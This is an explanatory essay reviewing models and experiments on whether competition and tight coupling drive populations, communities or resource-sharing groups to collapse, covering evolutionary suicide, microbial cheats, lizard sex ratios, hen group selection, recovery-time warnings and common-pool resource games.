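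In other models, the outcome depends on the setting. In *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals*, when animals could evolve their choice of site, the population usually became more stable. It went extinct only under particular conditions, such as scramble competition, in which everyone at a site shares the food, and a population that cannot recover once it becomes too small. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* describes soil microbes that release enzymes to free food for everyone. In a large population at a single isolated site, selection reduces this investment until the microbes die out. In smaller populations, cheats that release less enzyme may, by chance, fail to spread. A simulation with ten agents should therefore be run many times, even when theory predicts one outcome.

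Competition can also rise and fall without causing a collapse. Inside Science's *Battling Elk, Competitive Coyotes And The Soviet Union* (2014) describes a simulation by Sebastian Baldauf, Leif Engqvist and Franjo Weissing in which being competitive had drawbacks. When little was at stake, competitive and uncompetitive animals coexisted. When more was at stake, competitiveness rose until the drawbacks became too great, fell to zero and then began to rise again. The population sometimes died out when females preferred competitive males and conditions were hard.

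It is uncertain how often any of this happens in nature. López-Sepulcre and Rankin (2005), in *Can adaptation lead to extinction?*, wrote that nobody had yet tested evolutionary suicide empirically, although three recent studies suggested that it might occur.

### When coupled agents never settle

In *Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos* (1991), Stuart Kauffman and Sonke Johnsen instead asked whether species that keep adapting to each other ever reach a stable state. In their model, each species has N traits, which are either present or absent. Each trait contributes a random amount between 0 and 1 to the species' fitness, which is the average of these amounts. A trait's contribution depends on K other traits in the same species and on C traits in each species that its own species interacts with. For example, slippery feet become more useful to a fly once a frog has a sticky tongue.

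The species take turns. Each tries one random change and keeps it if it raises the species' fitness. A kept change may alter what is best for the other species. A high K gives a species many combinations that no single change can improve, so it soon gets stuck at one of them. If C is high, changes in other species keep making that combination improvable again, so the species starts changing again. As a rough guide, the system settles quickly if K is larger than S × C, where S is the number of species.

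With N = 24, K = 10 and C = 2, a system of four species settled within 2,000 generations, but systems of eight and 16 had not settled after 8,000. Among the 16 species, average fitness was only slightly above the 0.5 that random traits would give, and it sometimes fell below 0.4. Kauffman and Johnsen suggest that such drops would cause extinctions, but no species could die in these runs. If they are right, each extinction would also lower S, which would help the remaining species settle. The system would then lose members until it became calmer, rather than collapse totally.

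This evidence is more about coupling than about competition. The effects between species are random, so one species may help another that harms it. Selection could also make the system work better. In a grid of 25 species with C = 1, average fitness was highest when K was about 8 to 10. When two test species had a K closer to this range than their neighbours did, they became fitter and hardly affected the others. In the evolutionary suicide models, by contrast, what helps an individual eventually destroys the population.

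*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) varies competition directly. The players repeatedly choose among several actions with random but fixed payoffs. Each player keeps a score for every action, based on what that action would have earned in the past, and chooses high-scoring actions more often. One parameter sets how quickly players forget, and another sets whether they tend to gain together or at each other's expense.

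Players with opposed interests and long memories often never settled. Their choices changed chaotically, and an action sometimes almost disappeared for a long time before becoming common again. When players forgot quickly, they usually settled on one stable set of choices, so competition alone was not enough to cause chaos. Players with shared interests and long memories also settled, though on one of several possible outcomes.

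More players made chaos more likely. Sanders and colleagues estimate that for games with opposed interests, the range of settings in which play does not settle grows in proportion to the square root of one less than the number of players. Going from ten players to 100 would make that range about 3.3 times larger. They could simulate only two to five players, because a game with ten players and ten actions each needs a hundred billion payoffs. The estimate for larger groups comes from theory that assumes a very large number of actions. Chaos in this model is also different from collapse, because no player can go bankrupt and nothing the players do can damage the payoffs.

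A system can become steadier when it loses order. In *Active matter synchronization and synergetics*, Schweitzer, Andres and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 agents that each produced a good to trade and a private good that made their own production more robust. When high producers helped the others, production rose and fell in two synchronised groups. When agents instead switched at random between helping and competing, about half had to compete before this pattern broke down. Once competition dominated, production settled at constant levels. All the agents survived, so this was a loss of synchrony and not a collapse in any of the three senses.

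Their tests with two agents are closer to the question of reserves. One agent eventually went bankrupt when both invested only in the traded good, but the two coexisted under the same rule for competition when both used the private good. Schweitzer and colleagues set these investments themselves, however. Agents that invested only in the traded good could produce more, so competitive agents might abandon the private good if they could choose. The simulation with ten agents lets that choice evolve.

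### Checking whether the rules caused the result

The most informative check is to replace one assumption at a time and see whether the collapse disappears. For the simulation with ten agents, the main candidates are:

| Rule | Replacement | Why the result might change |
|---|---|---|
| An overloaded agent closes | It turns away the customers it cannot serve | Overload no longer causes closures |
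| Load moves to all open agents | Load moves only to two neighbours | Distant agents may survive, and others can copy their larger reserves |
| A total collapse ends the run | Agents from surviving groups refill the empty places | Reserves that keep a group alive can spread |
| Agents compare past earnings | Agents also estimate the risk of losing future earnings | Cutting reserves may no longer seem worthwhile |

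If letting cafés turn customers away prevents every collapse, the conclusion should apply only to systems that cannot refuse extra load. That is a much narrower claim, but it could still matter because some real systems may have this limitation.

Removing an assumption does not always make a system safer. Vitale and Kisdi (2018) revisited a model in which prey evolve to extinction and dropped its assumption that predator and prey live in isolation. Adding one more species created several possible routes to evolutionary suicide. However, *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* reports that cannibalism can remove the danger. Parvinen and Dieckmann list other possible safeguards, including costs of harvesting, movement between separate populations, and relatedness among neighbours.

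Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when the parameters change. It should vary several parameters at once, because one may matter only at certain values of another. For example, at s = 0 agents ignore earnings when they copy, so changing the cost of reserves has no effect on whether the system collapses. Someone who tested the cost only at that setting would wrongly conclude that it never matters.

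Independent re-implementation means that another programmer rebuilds the simulation from its written description without seeing the original code. Small choices can change the outcome. Kauffman and Johnsen found that when each species always took the best available change instead of trying a random one, the system could repeat the same cycle forever, which happened fairly often when K was below C. In the simulation with ten agents, a second programmer might let agents copy one after another instead of all at once, or make an agent close when its load exactly equals its capacity.

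The ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details) protocol, a standard format for describing simulations of this kind, helps prevent such misunderstandings. The overview covers the purpose, the agents and the order of events. The design concepts include how agents adapt and where chance enters. The details give the starting values, any outside data and the full rules.

Finally, the experimenter should search for settings where the claim fails. A program can look for values of c, p and n at which most runs with strong competition and tight coupling last 1,000 rounds, then repeat those runs with new seeds to check that the survivals were not luck. The experimenter should report the results as a map of where systems survive and where they collapse, because a single figure, such as "80 per cent of settings collapse", depends on the ranges chosen. Adding more settings with expensive reserves could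 raise that figure without any change in the model.

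## Running the test with microbes and animals

In the ten-agent simulation, a programmer set the rule for how smaller reserves spread. Experiments with living things need no such rule, because cells and animals that leave more offspring become more common. Biologists have run several experiments in which competition could damage a whole population, or in which they changed how strongly its members affected each other. Most had other aims, so their results only partly match the three kinds of collapse.

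### Competition that harms the whole population

*Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium, survives starvation by cooperating. Tens of thousands of cells gather in a mound, and a small minority become spores that can grow again when food returns. Some mutants, called cheats, make few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with normal cells. Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, mixed cheats with normal cells and put them through several cycles of starvation and regrowth. Some cheats persisted, but others drove themselves extinct. Schaal, Manhes and Velicer, in *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, write that cheats have repeatedly spread fast in such experiments, and that the population sometimes crashed or died out.

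A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that cheats start as 10 per cent of the cells and that each cheat leaves twice as many spores as each normal cell. If all the cells are normal, a tenth of them become spores, and if some are cheats, proportionally fewer do. At the first starvation, 9 per cent of the cells survive. The ratio of cheats to normal cells doubles with every cycle, so by the seventh starvation only 12 per cent of the cells are normal and 1.2 per cent survive. If the survivors can multiply at most fiftyfold before food runs out again, the population returns to full size after each of the first six starvations, but from the seventh on it shrinks by a larger fraction each time.

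Bacteria can do this kind of damage without being defective. *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium* (Fiegna and Velicer, 2005) describes an experiment in which nine strains from distant places were starved in all 36 possible pairs. All nine could make spores, so they were rivals, not cheats. In most pairs, at least one strain strongly harmed the other. In a majority of the mixtures, the harm went both ways and lowered the total number of spores, sometimes to the point of total collapse, with the whole population dying out.

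Other experiments with the same species had milder outcomes. Schaal and colleagues found that the advantage of cheating generally shrank or vanished when the bacteria had grown with little food beforehand. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes an experiment in which cheats exploited a cooperative strain until the cooperators evolved a way to suppress them, probably by releasing a substance that inhibits them. If cooperators can evolve this defence before the cheats take over, the population may survive.

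Competition for mates can also harm a population. Le Galliard, Fitze and colleagues (2005), in *Sex ratio bias, male aggression, and population collapse in lizards*, set up 12 enclosures of common lizards, each with about 73 animals. Six had 14 adult males and four adult females, and the other six had the reverse. After a year, the average population had fallen to 35 in the enclosures that started with more adult males and risen to 118 in those that started with more adult females.

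Enclosures with fewer adult females would produce fewer young even without competition, which explains part of this gap, so measures for each female are more informative. Females in the male-biased enclosures were more likely to die and had about two fewer surviving hatchlings each. They had more than twice as many mating scars, and wounds covered about 16 per cent of their backs, compared with 6 per cent in the other enclosures. The extra deaths came during the spring mating season, not before winter, which suggests that they were caused by aggression during mating rather than a shortage of food.

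Biologists had often expected an excess of males to correct itself, because the males would fight each other, die or leave. Le Galliard and colleagues found no increase in male deaths or departures. More females died instead, and the share of males rose from 57 to 81 per cent in a year. This is worrying even without an extinction, but the evidence for extinction comes mainly from a simulation based on field data. Compared with a model that ignored the sexes, the risk of extinction grew twice as fast when the model included the sexes and about ten times as fast when it also included male aggression. The six enclosures in each treatment were also not fully independent, because the researchers moved any lizard that left one enclosure into another with the same treatment.

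Two field studies report similar cases. Grayson, Mitchell and colleagues (2014), in *Sex Ratio Bias and Extinction Risk in an Isolated Population of Tuatara*, describe a shrinking share of females among tuatara, a lizard-like reptile, on a small island in New Zealand. *Sex Ratio Bias Triggers Demographic Suicide in a Dense Tortoise Population* reports that a skewed sex ratio and coercive mating are driving wild tortoises towards extinction. Pandey (2026), in *Sexual Selection Associated With an Aggressive Male Phenotype Reduces Population Size*, linked an aggressive type of male to smaller populations. The two field studies have no comparison group, so the lizard enclosures remain the better evidence about cause.

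### Breeding hens by the group

A farmer who breeds from the hens that lay the most eggs may unintentionally favour hens that do well by injuring their cage mates. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) tried breeding from whole groups instead. According to the review *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, hens with the same father lived together in cages of nine, and Muir kept or rejected each family based on how its cage performed. Annual mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth. The number of eggs per hen placed in a cage rose from 91 to 237.

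Muir's control hens were unselected and lived alone, so the result does not show how selecting groups compares with selecting individuals, although people often cite it for that comparison. The control hens' mortality in the sixth generation was 9.1 per cent, so selection had made life in a group about as safe as life alone. Muir also had only one selected line, so the result is a single independent case.

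An experiment with Japanese quail did make the comparison. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes two lines that breeders selected for weight while restricting access to food. They selected one line only for the effect of a bird's genes on its own weight, and the other also for the effect on its companions' weight. After 23 rounds of selection, birds in the first line were no heavier and deaths had increased by about 0.32 per hatch, while birds in the second line had become heavier. The increase in deaths is only about twice its standard error, and there was again only one line of each kind, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

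The breeders of the hens and quail set the criterion for success, much as the rules of a market or game do. Both results fit Critch's suggestion that changing the rules of interaction matters more than replacing the participants. But neither experiment measured collapse, because breeders replace dead birds and would stop long before a line died out.

### When a rival species protects cooperation

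Yeast that lives on ordinary sugar makes an enzyme that splits the sugar outside the cell into simpler sugars, mainly glucose, that it can eat. About 99 per cent of these simpler sugars drift away to other cells, so cheats that lack the enzyme can live on them without using resources to make it. Even so, *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* reports that cheats and cooperators, the cells that make the enzyme, usually ended up coexisting. When cooperators are rare, cheats have little sugar to eat, and the 1 per cent that a cooperator keeps gives it the advantage.

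Celiker and Gore (2012), in *Competition between species can stabilize public-goods cooperation within a species*, added a competitor, the gut bacterium *E. coli*, to yeast cultures. Every two days they moved a thousandth of each culture into fresh food. Cooperators started as 10 per cent of the yeast. After ten days they made up about 14 per cent of the yeast grown alone and about 45 per cent of the yeast grown with bacteria. Each treatment had three cultures. When they added plenty of glucose, so that the yeast didn't need the enzyme, the bacteria made no such difference.

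This experiment also separated the effect of competition from that of scarcity. The bacteria used up nutrients and kept the yeast sparse, which alone could have favoured cooperators. To check, Celiker and Gore grew yeast without bacteria and limited one nutrient, either uracil or phosphate. The share of cooperators rose as the yeast became sparser, and by the same amount for both nutrients. But at the same density of yeast, the share was higher when bacteria were present. Mutant bacteria that took up little glucose had a smaller effect, which suggests that ordinary bacteria favoured cooperators partly by eating the loose sugar before the cheats could.

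Stronger competition from bacteria raised the share of cooperators among the yeast but left fewer yeast cells in total. Celiker and Gore controlled how strongly the bacteria competed by adding a buffer, a chemical that resists changes in acidity. The bacteria grew denser with more buffer. At the highest level they displaced the yeast altogether, and with no buffer the bacteria died out. The two species lasted together only at the levels in between. Whether stronger competition seems to help the yeast therefore depends on whether one measures the share of cooperators or the number of yeast cells.

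The effect also depended on the competitor. When Celiker and Gore used *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium that releases glucose itself, the cheats gained instead. Cooperation can also spread without another species. Raj and Saini (2024), in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, grew cooperating and cheating yeast together for about 200 generations. In every parallel line, cooperators became more common after duplicating stretches of their DNA, which probably let them keep more of the sugar for themselves. Competition between cheats and cooperators ended in extinction for some bacteria but in more cooperation for this yeast. One plausible reason for the difference is that yeast cooperators keep a little of what they make.

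### Stronger interactions and more species

May's stability criterion predicts that a community becomes unstable as it gains species or its interactions become stronger. *Emergent phases of ecological diversity and dynamics mapped in microcosms* (Hu, Amor and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of prediction with communities of bacteria. As the researchers increased either the number of species or the strength of interactions, the communities passed through three phases in the order theory predicted. At first, all the species coexisted at steady levels. Then some species disappeared and the rest stayed steady. Finally, the populations kept rising and falling.

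Instability therefore led to fluctuations, not to total collapse. Hu and colleagues also found that fluctuations and a high number of species reinforced each other. A declining species may recover when conditions swing back, whereas in a steady community it would continue to decline. *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities* (Hu, Barbier and colleagues, 2025) reports newer experiments in which fluctuating communities had more species than stable ones and were easier for a new species to enter. An experimenter who used instability as a measure of collapse would have classified some of the most diverse communities as failures.

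Stronger interactions did destroy some smaller systems. In *Strength of species interactions determines biodiversity and stability in microbial communities*, Ratzke, Barrere and Gore (2020) changed how strongly soil bacteria interacted by changing the amount of glucose and urea in their food. With more of these nutrients, bacteria grow more and change the acidity of their surroundings more. The researchers grew eight species in all 28 possible pairs for five days, moving a tenth of each culture into fresh medium every day. The two species in a pair often coexisted when nutrients were low, but when nutrients were high, one usually displaced the other or, in many cases, both died out.

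To find out why, Ratzke and colleagues also grew each species in liquid that it or another species had already used, which made 64 combinations. With little food, the bacteria grew less in used liquid but rarely stopped growing, and adding fresh nutrients relieved the effect, as expected if they were competing for food. With rich food, many species could not grow at all in the used liquid, and fresh nutrients did not help. The liquid had become toxic, mostly because it was too acidic or alkaline. In ten of the 64 combinations, the used liquid improved growth.

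The bacteria were therefore damaging something they shared, as people do when they overfish, except that here more abundant food made the damage worse. Suppose two species can both live between pH 6 and pH 8, where a lower number means more acid. If each lowers the pH by 0.4, it falls from 7 to 6.2 and both live. If richer food doubles the effect, the pH falls to 5.4 and both die. This resembles Schmachtenberger's argument that growing power lets rivals exceed what their surroundings can absorb. But if one species lowers the pH and the other raises it by the same amount, the effects cancel with or without the richer food, even though the species may compete for the same food.

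A species can also poison itself without a competitor. Ratzke and colleagues call the extinctions ecological suicide, a term that doesn't imply competition. Before attributing a pair's extinction to competition, an experimenter would have to grow each species alone in the same rich medium, just as the fishery test needs a treatment with one harvester. The number of pairs also overstates the sample size, because each of the eight species appears in seven pairs.

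Whole communities fared better than many pairs. Ratzke and colleagues grew bacteria from compost, a flowerpot and a backyard under the same two conditions. With little food, more species survived and the mixture changed gradually. With rich food, the communities lost species and jumped between states with only a few species, while their total mass and acidity fluctuated widely. Adding a strong buffer reduced the loss of species. These are signs of instability and perhaps of temporary functional collapse, but the communities did not disappear.

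Size alone may explain some of this difference. If a change in acidity has a 70 per cent chance of killing any given species, and the species respond independently, it kills both species in a pair 49 per cent of the time but all 20 species in a larger community only 0.08 per cent of the time. Experiments with two agents may therefore produce total collapses that a larger and more varied system would avoid.

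### Populations linked by movement

Separate populations can also be coupled, when animals move between them. G. F. Gause, who studied single-celled predators and prey in the 1930s, could keep both alive together only by adding more prey from time to time. Huffaker (1958), in *Experimental studies on predation*, used a mite that fed on oranges and a second species of mite that fed on the first. According to a biology textbook from Macmillan, Huffaker provided toothpicks that the orange-eating mites could climb and then drift from on silk threads, escaping the predators to reach oranges that had no mites yet. The two species then went through three cycles of growth and decline, and might have gone on if the supply of oranges had continued.

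More movement therefore helped the system last, which contradicts the simplest version of the claim that coupling causes collapse. The toothpicks helped because they let the prey escape. A bridge that only the predators could use would have added just as much coupling but probably made the system collapse sooner. Experimenters who vary the number of links should also record what travels along them and who benefits.

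In *Experimental studies on predation* (Huffaker, Shea and Herman, 1963), a follow-up with the same two species, the researchers spread the food widely over three shelves of wire grid. The mites lasted 490 days before disease, not overexploitation by the predators, ended the run. A survival analysis would censor this run at 490 days if disease were unrelated to the risk of overexploitation. That is uncertain, because disease may spread faster when mites are numerous. Tripling the food while keeping everything else the same made the system less likely to last, as with the soil bacteria. The predators then overexploited the prey every time, at the end of the prey's first crash.

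The best amount of movement depends on whether the populations rise and fall together. Suppose predators have a 50 per cent chance of wiping out the prey in each of ten patches in a given season. If the patches are independent, the chance that all ten are empty at once is about 0.1 per cent, and prey from any surviving patch can refill the others later. If movement is so frequent that all the patches rise and fall together, the chance is 50 per cent. With no movement, nothing refills an empty patch, so the patches are lost one by one. An intermediate level of coupling can therefore be safest, as it was against the largest cascades within one of Brummitt and colleagues' networks.

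### Recovery time as a warning sign

A collapse can take too long to wait for in an experiment. But a population close to a point of no return usually recovers more slowly from small disturbances, and an experimenter can measure this while the population is still alive. In yeast grown on ordinary sugar, for example, a few scattered cells grow slowly because most of the sugar they split drifts away. The cells grow better at higher densities, until they become crowded. Celiker and Gore write that a growth model with this feature closely matched data that Dai and colleagues published in 2012, including a sudden collapse of the yeast as conditions worsened.

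The simplest equation with this feature is

dx/dt = x²(1 − x) − mx

where x is the density of the yeast and m is the rate at which the experimenter removes cells by diluting the culture. Growth per cell is x(1 − x), which first rises with density and then falls. The population is steady when growth per cell equals m, which happens at two densities:

x = (1 ± √(1 − 4m))/2

The population settles at the higher of the two densities. Below the lower one, the cells grow too slowly to replace the losses, and the population cannot recover. As m increases, the two densities move closer together. They meet when m reaches 0.25, and beyond that the yeast always dies out.

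To find how fast a small disturbance fades, one differentiates the right side of the equation at the higher density. The result is that the disturbance shrinks at the rate x√(1 − 4m), which falls to zero as m approaches 0.25:

| Dilution rate (m) | Density at which the yeast settles | Point of no recovery | Time for a small disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
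| 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 5.8 |
| 0.2475 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 12.6 |

Between the first row and the third, density falls by only a third, but recovery takes six times as long. Someone who measured only density could easily miss how close the yeast was to collapse.

The experimenter could start pairs of identical cultures, remove 5 per cent of the cells from one culture in each pair, and count how many days it takes for the gap between them to halve. Comparing each disturbed culture with its undisturbed twin accounts for changes that would have happened anyway. Recovery times for all four combinations of competition and coupling could show that one combination is closer to collapse, even if every culture survives. Because recovery time is a number, it also often reveals a difference with fewer runs than a yes-or-no outcome would.

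Slow recovery can be a sign that one agent is about to win rather than that the whole system is about to collapse. In the Lotka–Volterra model with five agents, a gap between two agents takes about 4 units of time to halve when the strength of competition, a, is 0.5, and about 32 when a is 0.9. This slowing precedes the single winner that appears once a exceeds 1. But if all five agents shrink slightly together, the loss halves in 0.7 units of time at either level of competition. The experimenter should therefore measure how quickly both the gaps and the total recover. If only the gaps close slowly, one agent may be about to win, whereas slow recovery of the total suggests danger to the whole system.

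The method has two other limits. It requires a steady level to return to, which the fluctuating communities of Hu and colleagues did not have. Also, a culture that recovers from a small disturbance may not recover from a large one. At a dilution rate of 0.24, removing slightly more than a third of the yeast at once would kill the culture, while at 0.09 killing it would take a loss of 89 per cent.

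### Competition and coupling in one experiment

None of these experiments changed competition and coupling separately and then recorded which populations collapsed:

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Competition or coupling | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiegna and Velicer, 2003 | Which cheats they mixed with normal cells | Competition | Extinction |
| Le Galliard and colleagues | Ratio of males to females | Competition | Population halved |
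| Muir | Breeding from whole groups | Competition | 68% of hens died in a year, early in the selection |
| Celiker and Gore | Presence of bacteria, and buffer | Competition | One species displaced the other |
| Ratzke and colleagues | Food and buffer | Both at once | Both species in a pair died |
| Hu and colleagues, 2022 | Number of species and strength of interaction | Both at once | Loss of some species; lasting fluctuations |
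| Huffaker and colleagues, 1963 | Amount of food | Neither separately | Predators overexploited the prey |

Two designs come close. Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, compared a commercial strain of hens, an unselected strain and one that breeders had selected by group for seven generations. They kept each strain in single cages and in cages of 12, with 48 units of each kind. They therefore varied independently how the hens tend to treat each other and how much contact they have. But a hen alone has no rivals to peck or push aside, so a single cage removes competition along with coupling. Craig and Muir also studied behaviour rather than collapse, and their cages could not collapse because they replaced the hens that died.

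Ratzke and colleagues grew their 28 pairs in all four combinations of poor or rich food and weak or strong buffer. Rich food led to a loss of coexistence when the buffer was weak, but not when it was strong. The joint reading predicts this pattern if rich food stands for competition and weak buffer for tight coupling. But it is doubtful that rich food stands for competition, because it also gave each species more power to change the acidity, and the used-liquid tests showed that competition for nutrients was not the main cause of harm.

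A more direct test could still use the buffer to vary coupling, but vary competition through diet. Two strains of bacteria would either share one sugar or each have a sugar that the other cannot eat, with the same total amount of food. Celiker and Gore, like Ratzke and colleagues, grew their cultures in plates with 96 wells. If each well is a run, four plates can hold the 380 runs needed to detect the 20-point interaction in the earlier example. Every plate should contain all four combinations of coupling and competition, so that a fault in one plate is not mistaken for a treatment effect.

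The experimenter would first have to check that the buffer changes only the coupling. In Celiker and Gore's cultures, the buffer also let the bacteria grow denser, which strengthened their competition with the yeast. In a pilot, the experimenter could grow each strain alone at both buffer levels and keep only those that grow about equally well at either.

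## Running the test with human participants

Unlike bacteria and hens, people can see a collapse coming and agree to prevent it. Human experiments can therefore test whether competition destroys a system even when its members understand the danger. Economists have run several experiments in which small groups share a resource they can destroy, and the groups did much better in some experiments than in others.

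### Groups that destroyed what they shared

Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources*, had groups take from a shared resource over repeated rounds. The more a group took beyond a safe amount, the more likely the resource was to disappear, ending everyone's earnings from it. The researchers compared participants' choices with the game's subgame perfect equilibria, which are sets of plans where no player could gain by being the only one to deviate at any stage.

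When the equilibrium carried a real risk of destruction, every group destroyed the resource, and most did so quickly. Another version had a second equilibrium that was completely safe and paid almost the maximum. The groups did not settle there, although all of them would have earned more by doing so.

A group can miss a safe outcome that suits everyone. Suppose eight people can each safely take five units per round, worth 1 each. Each person can also take two extra units worth 0.4 each, but every extra unit adds half a percentage point to the chance that the resource disappears before the next round. The session itself has a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round.

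If nobody takes extra, a resource that survives the round is worth 95 to each person in expected future earnings. Taking two extra units earns a person 0.8 but raises the risk of losing the resource by one percentage point, which reduces their expected future earnings by 0.95, so it isn't worthwhile. If everyone takes extra, the resource has an 8 per cent chance of disappearing each round and only a 19 per cent chance of lasting 20 rounds. Its survival is then worth only about 44 to each person. Two extra units still earn 0.8 but reduce expected future earnings by only 0.44, so everyone keeps taking them. People who expect the others to overuse the resource therefore have a reason to overuse it too.

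Letting participants talk might change that expectation. Muller and Vickers (1996), in *Communication in a Common Pool Resource Environment with Probabilistic Destruction*, repeated the experiment and again saw rapid destruction when participants could not communicate. They then let five groups talk face to face. Three stayed in the safe zone, and two quickly destroyed the resource. With only five groups, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Success depended heavily on whether a leader emerged, but the researchers did not assign leaders, so groups already likely to agree may also have been more likely to produce one.

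### Groups that became more careful

In *Potential Disasters can Turn the Tragedy into Success*, Lindahl, Crépin and Schill (2016) found that the threat of a sudden drop in a resource made groups manage it better. They recruited 150 people at Stockholm University and divided them into 41 groups, most of four and some of three. Each group shared a stock of 50 units worth five Swedish kronor (about 65 US cents) apiece. Participants wrote down their harvests privately, and after each period the experimenter announced how much stock was left. Participants could talk at any time and did not know when the game would end.

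In both versions of the game, the stock could grow by at most nine units per period and could not reproduce below five units. The versions differed only when the stock fell below 20. In one, growth then dropped abruptly from seven units per period to one and did not recover until the stock had reached 25. A group that let the stock fall to 19 would therefore have to stop harvesting for six periods to restore faster growth. In the other version, growth slowed gradually.

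A planner would do equally well in either version, by taking 25 units in the first period and nine in each later one. This would yield 142 units over 14 periods, whereas taking everything at once would yield 50. The groups, however, did better when they faced the sudden drop:

| | Gradual slowing | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 21 | 20 |
| Groups that over-exploited the stock | 57% | 20% |
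| Average share of the best possible earnings | 51% | 84% |
| Average earnings per person, in kronor | 147 | 177 |

The difference in over-exploitation is 37 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 65. Over-exploitation meant taking more than the planner would, and a group could do that and still have fish at the end, so these percentages are not collapse rates. Most of the remaining inefficiency in the sudden-drop groups came from taking too little.

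The experiment also had no safe resource for comparison, because both stocks would die out below five units. The sudden drop put a recoverable loss ahead of the permanent one, which may have given the group an obvious place to stop. If so, the result does not show that people become careful whenever a resource can collapse.

Lindahl and colleagues propose that the threat led people to talk more effectively, which helped them cooperate and share what they knew. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself. Participants rated their group's communication after the game, when those who had done well might remember it more favourably. The researchers had ratings for only 30 of the 41 groups and filled the gaps partly with averages from other groups in the same version, which makes the difference in communication between the versions look more certain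 than it is.

They also report that the threat helped even among groups that cooperated. Under one definition of cooperation, the 15 cooperative groups with the sudden drop reached 85 per cent of the best possible earnings, compared with 68 per cent for the ten without it. The published test gives a probability below 0.001 that chance alone would produce such a difference. If each group counts once, I calculate a probability of about 0.1 from the published averages and spreads.

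The published test probably counted each period as a separate observation. A further analysis accounted for the dependence between periods in the same group and still found a clear effect. The finding may therefore well be right, but it is based on 25 groups.

### Which difference in design mattered

The two main experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain why one set of groups failed and the other mostly succeeded:

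| Feature | Walker and Gardner | Lindahl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | None | Allowed throughout |
| Group size | Eight | Three or four |
| Result of taking too much | A chance of losing everything | A certain drop in growth, which the group could reverse |

Communication is the best-supported explanation, because Muller and Vickers varied it while keeping the same kind of resource. It can't be the whole explanation, since two of their five groups that could talk failed. In Stockholm, the groups facing gradual slowing could also talk, and more than half of them over-exploited the stock.

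Information about the resource seems to help less on its own. Lindahl and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which participants could not communicate. In Herr and colleagues' experiment, participants received no reports on the state of the resource and raced to use it up. In Osés-Eraso and colleagues' experiment, participants received reports and became more cautious as the stock shrank, but still exhausted it.

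Certainty about the danger may also matter. A group that knows growth will drop once the resource falls below 20 units can agree to keep it above 20, whereas a group facing a gradually rising risk has no obvious place to stop. Spencer, Bonfrisco and Russell (2025), in *Appropriation behaviour predicted by environmental uncertainty, but not social uncertainty*, studied 83 pairs of people sharing a resource over many rounds. They found that uncertainty about the environment predicted how much people took, but uncertainty about the other person did not. The result may differ in larger groups, where each person has more partners to worry about.

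Participants also differ in how willing they are to follow a costly rule. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* describes a model in which a resource that regrows fast enough survives even if everyone is selfish, while a slower one runs out. In the laboratory, the resource survived only when it regrew fast enough and the group had enough rule-followers. The researchers had measured each person's willingness beforehand. An experimenter should therefore do the same and assign people to groups at random.

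An experimenter could separate the explanations by keeping the resource and group size fixed and varying only whether people can talk and whether the danger point is certain. *Identifying factors influencing exploitation strategies and cooperation in commons dilemmas* offers a simple way to create the uncertainty. Its 87 participants, in groups of three or four, saw two possible patterns of growth and did not know which applied.

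None of these experiments varied competition. Participants kept what they took, so they were rivals in every treatment. The experiments lacked a comparison group that shared the same resource but split its total earnings equally, which would remove the reward for taking more than the others. If such groups destroyed the resource just as often, confusion about the rules would explain the destruction better than rivalry.

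### Adding competitors to a market

Adding rivals is another way to strengthen competition. *Governing a Groundwater Commons* (Gardner, Moore and Walker, 1997) examined three legal rules for groundwater in laboratory experiments. One let users own whatever they pumped, one limited the number of competitors by restricting entry, and one limited how much each competitor could pump by setting a quota.

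A market game shows what to expect from the number alone. Suppose each firm chooses how much to produce at a cost of 10 per unit, and all of them sell at a price of 100 minus their total output. The firms would earn most by producing 45 units between them. If each instead does the best it can given what the others produce, n firms make 90/(n + 1) units each:

| Firms | Total output | Combined profit | Gain to one firm from breaking an agreement to produce 45 in total |
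|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 1,800 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 72 | 1,296 | 56% |
| 5 | 75 | 1,125 | 80% |

Going from two firms to four makes cheating on an agreement much more tempting, so agreements should fail more often. When they fail, the market supplies more goods, so an experimenter might report a decline by measuring profit or an improvement by measuring output.

Bankruptcy does not necessarily turn this into a collapse either. If each firm also pays a fixed cost of 300 per round, five firms lose 75 each. Once one leaves, the remaining four make a profit of 24 each and can stay in the market.

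Changing the number of firms usually changes the number of people who must agree, which could affect the result even without stronger competition. To avoid this, the experimenter could recruit four people for every session. In one treatment, each person would run a firm. In the other, the four would be split into pairs, and each pair would run a firm and share its profit.

### Competition that wastes money

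In a contest, people spend resources to win a prize and lose what they spend whether or not they win. Lobbying and arms races have this form. Suppose the prize is 100 and each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. If everyone does the best they can given what the others spend, n people spend a total of 100(n − 1)/n. Two people therefore waste 50 between them, four waste 75 and ten waste 90.

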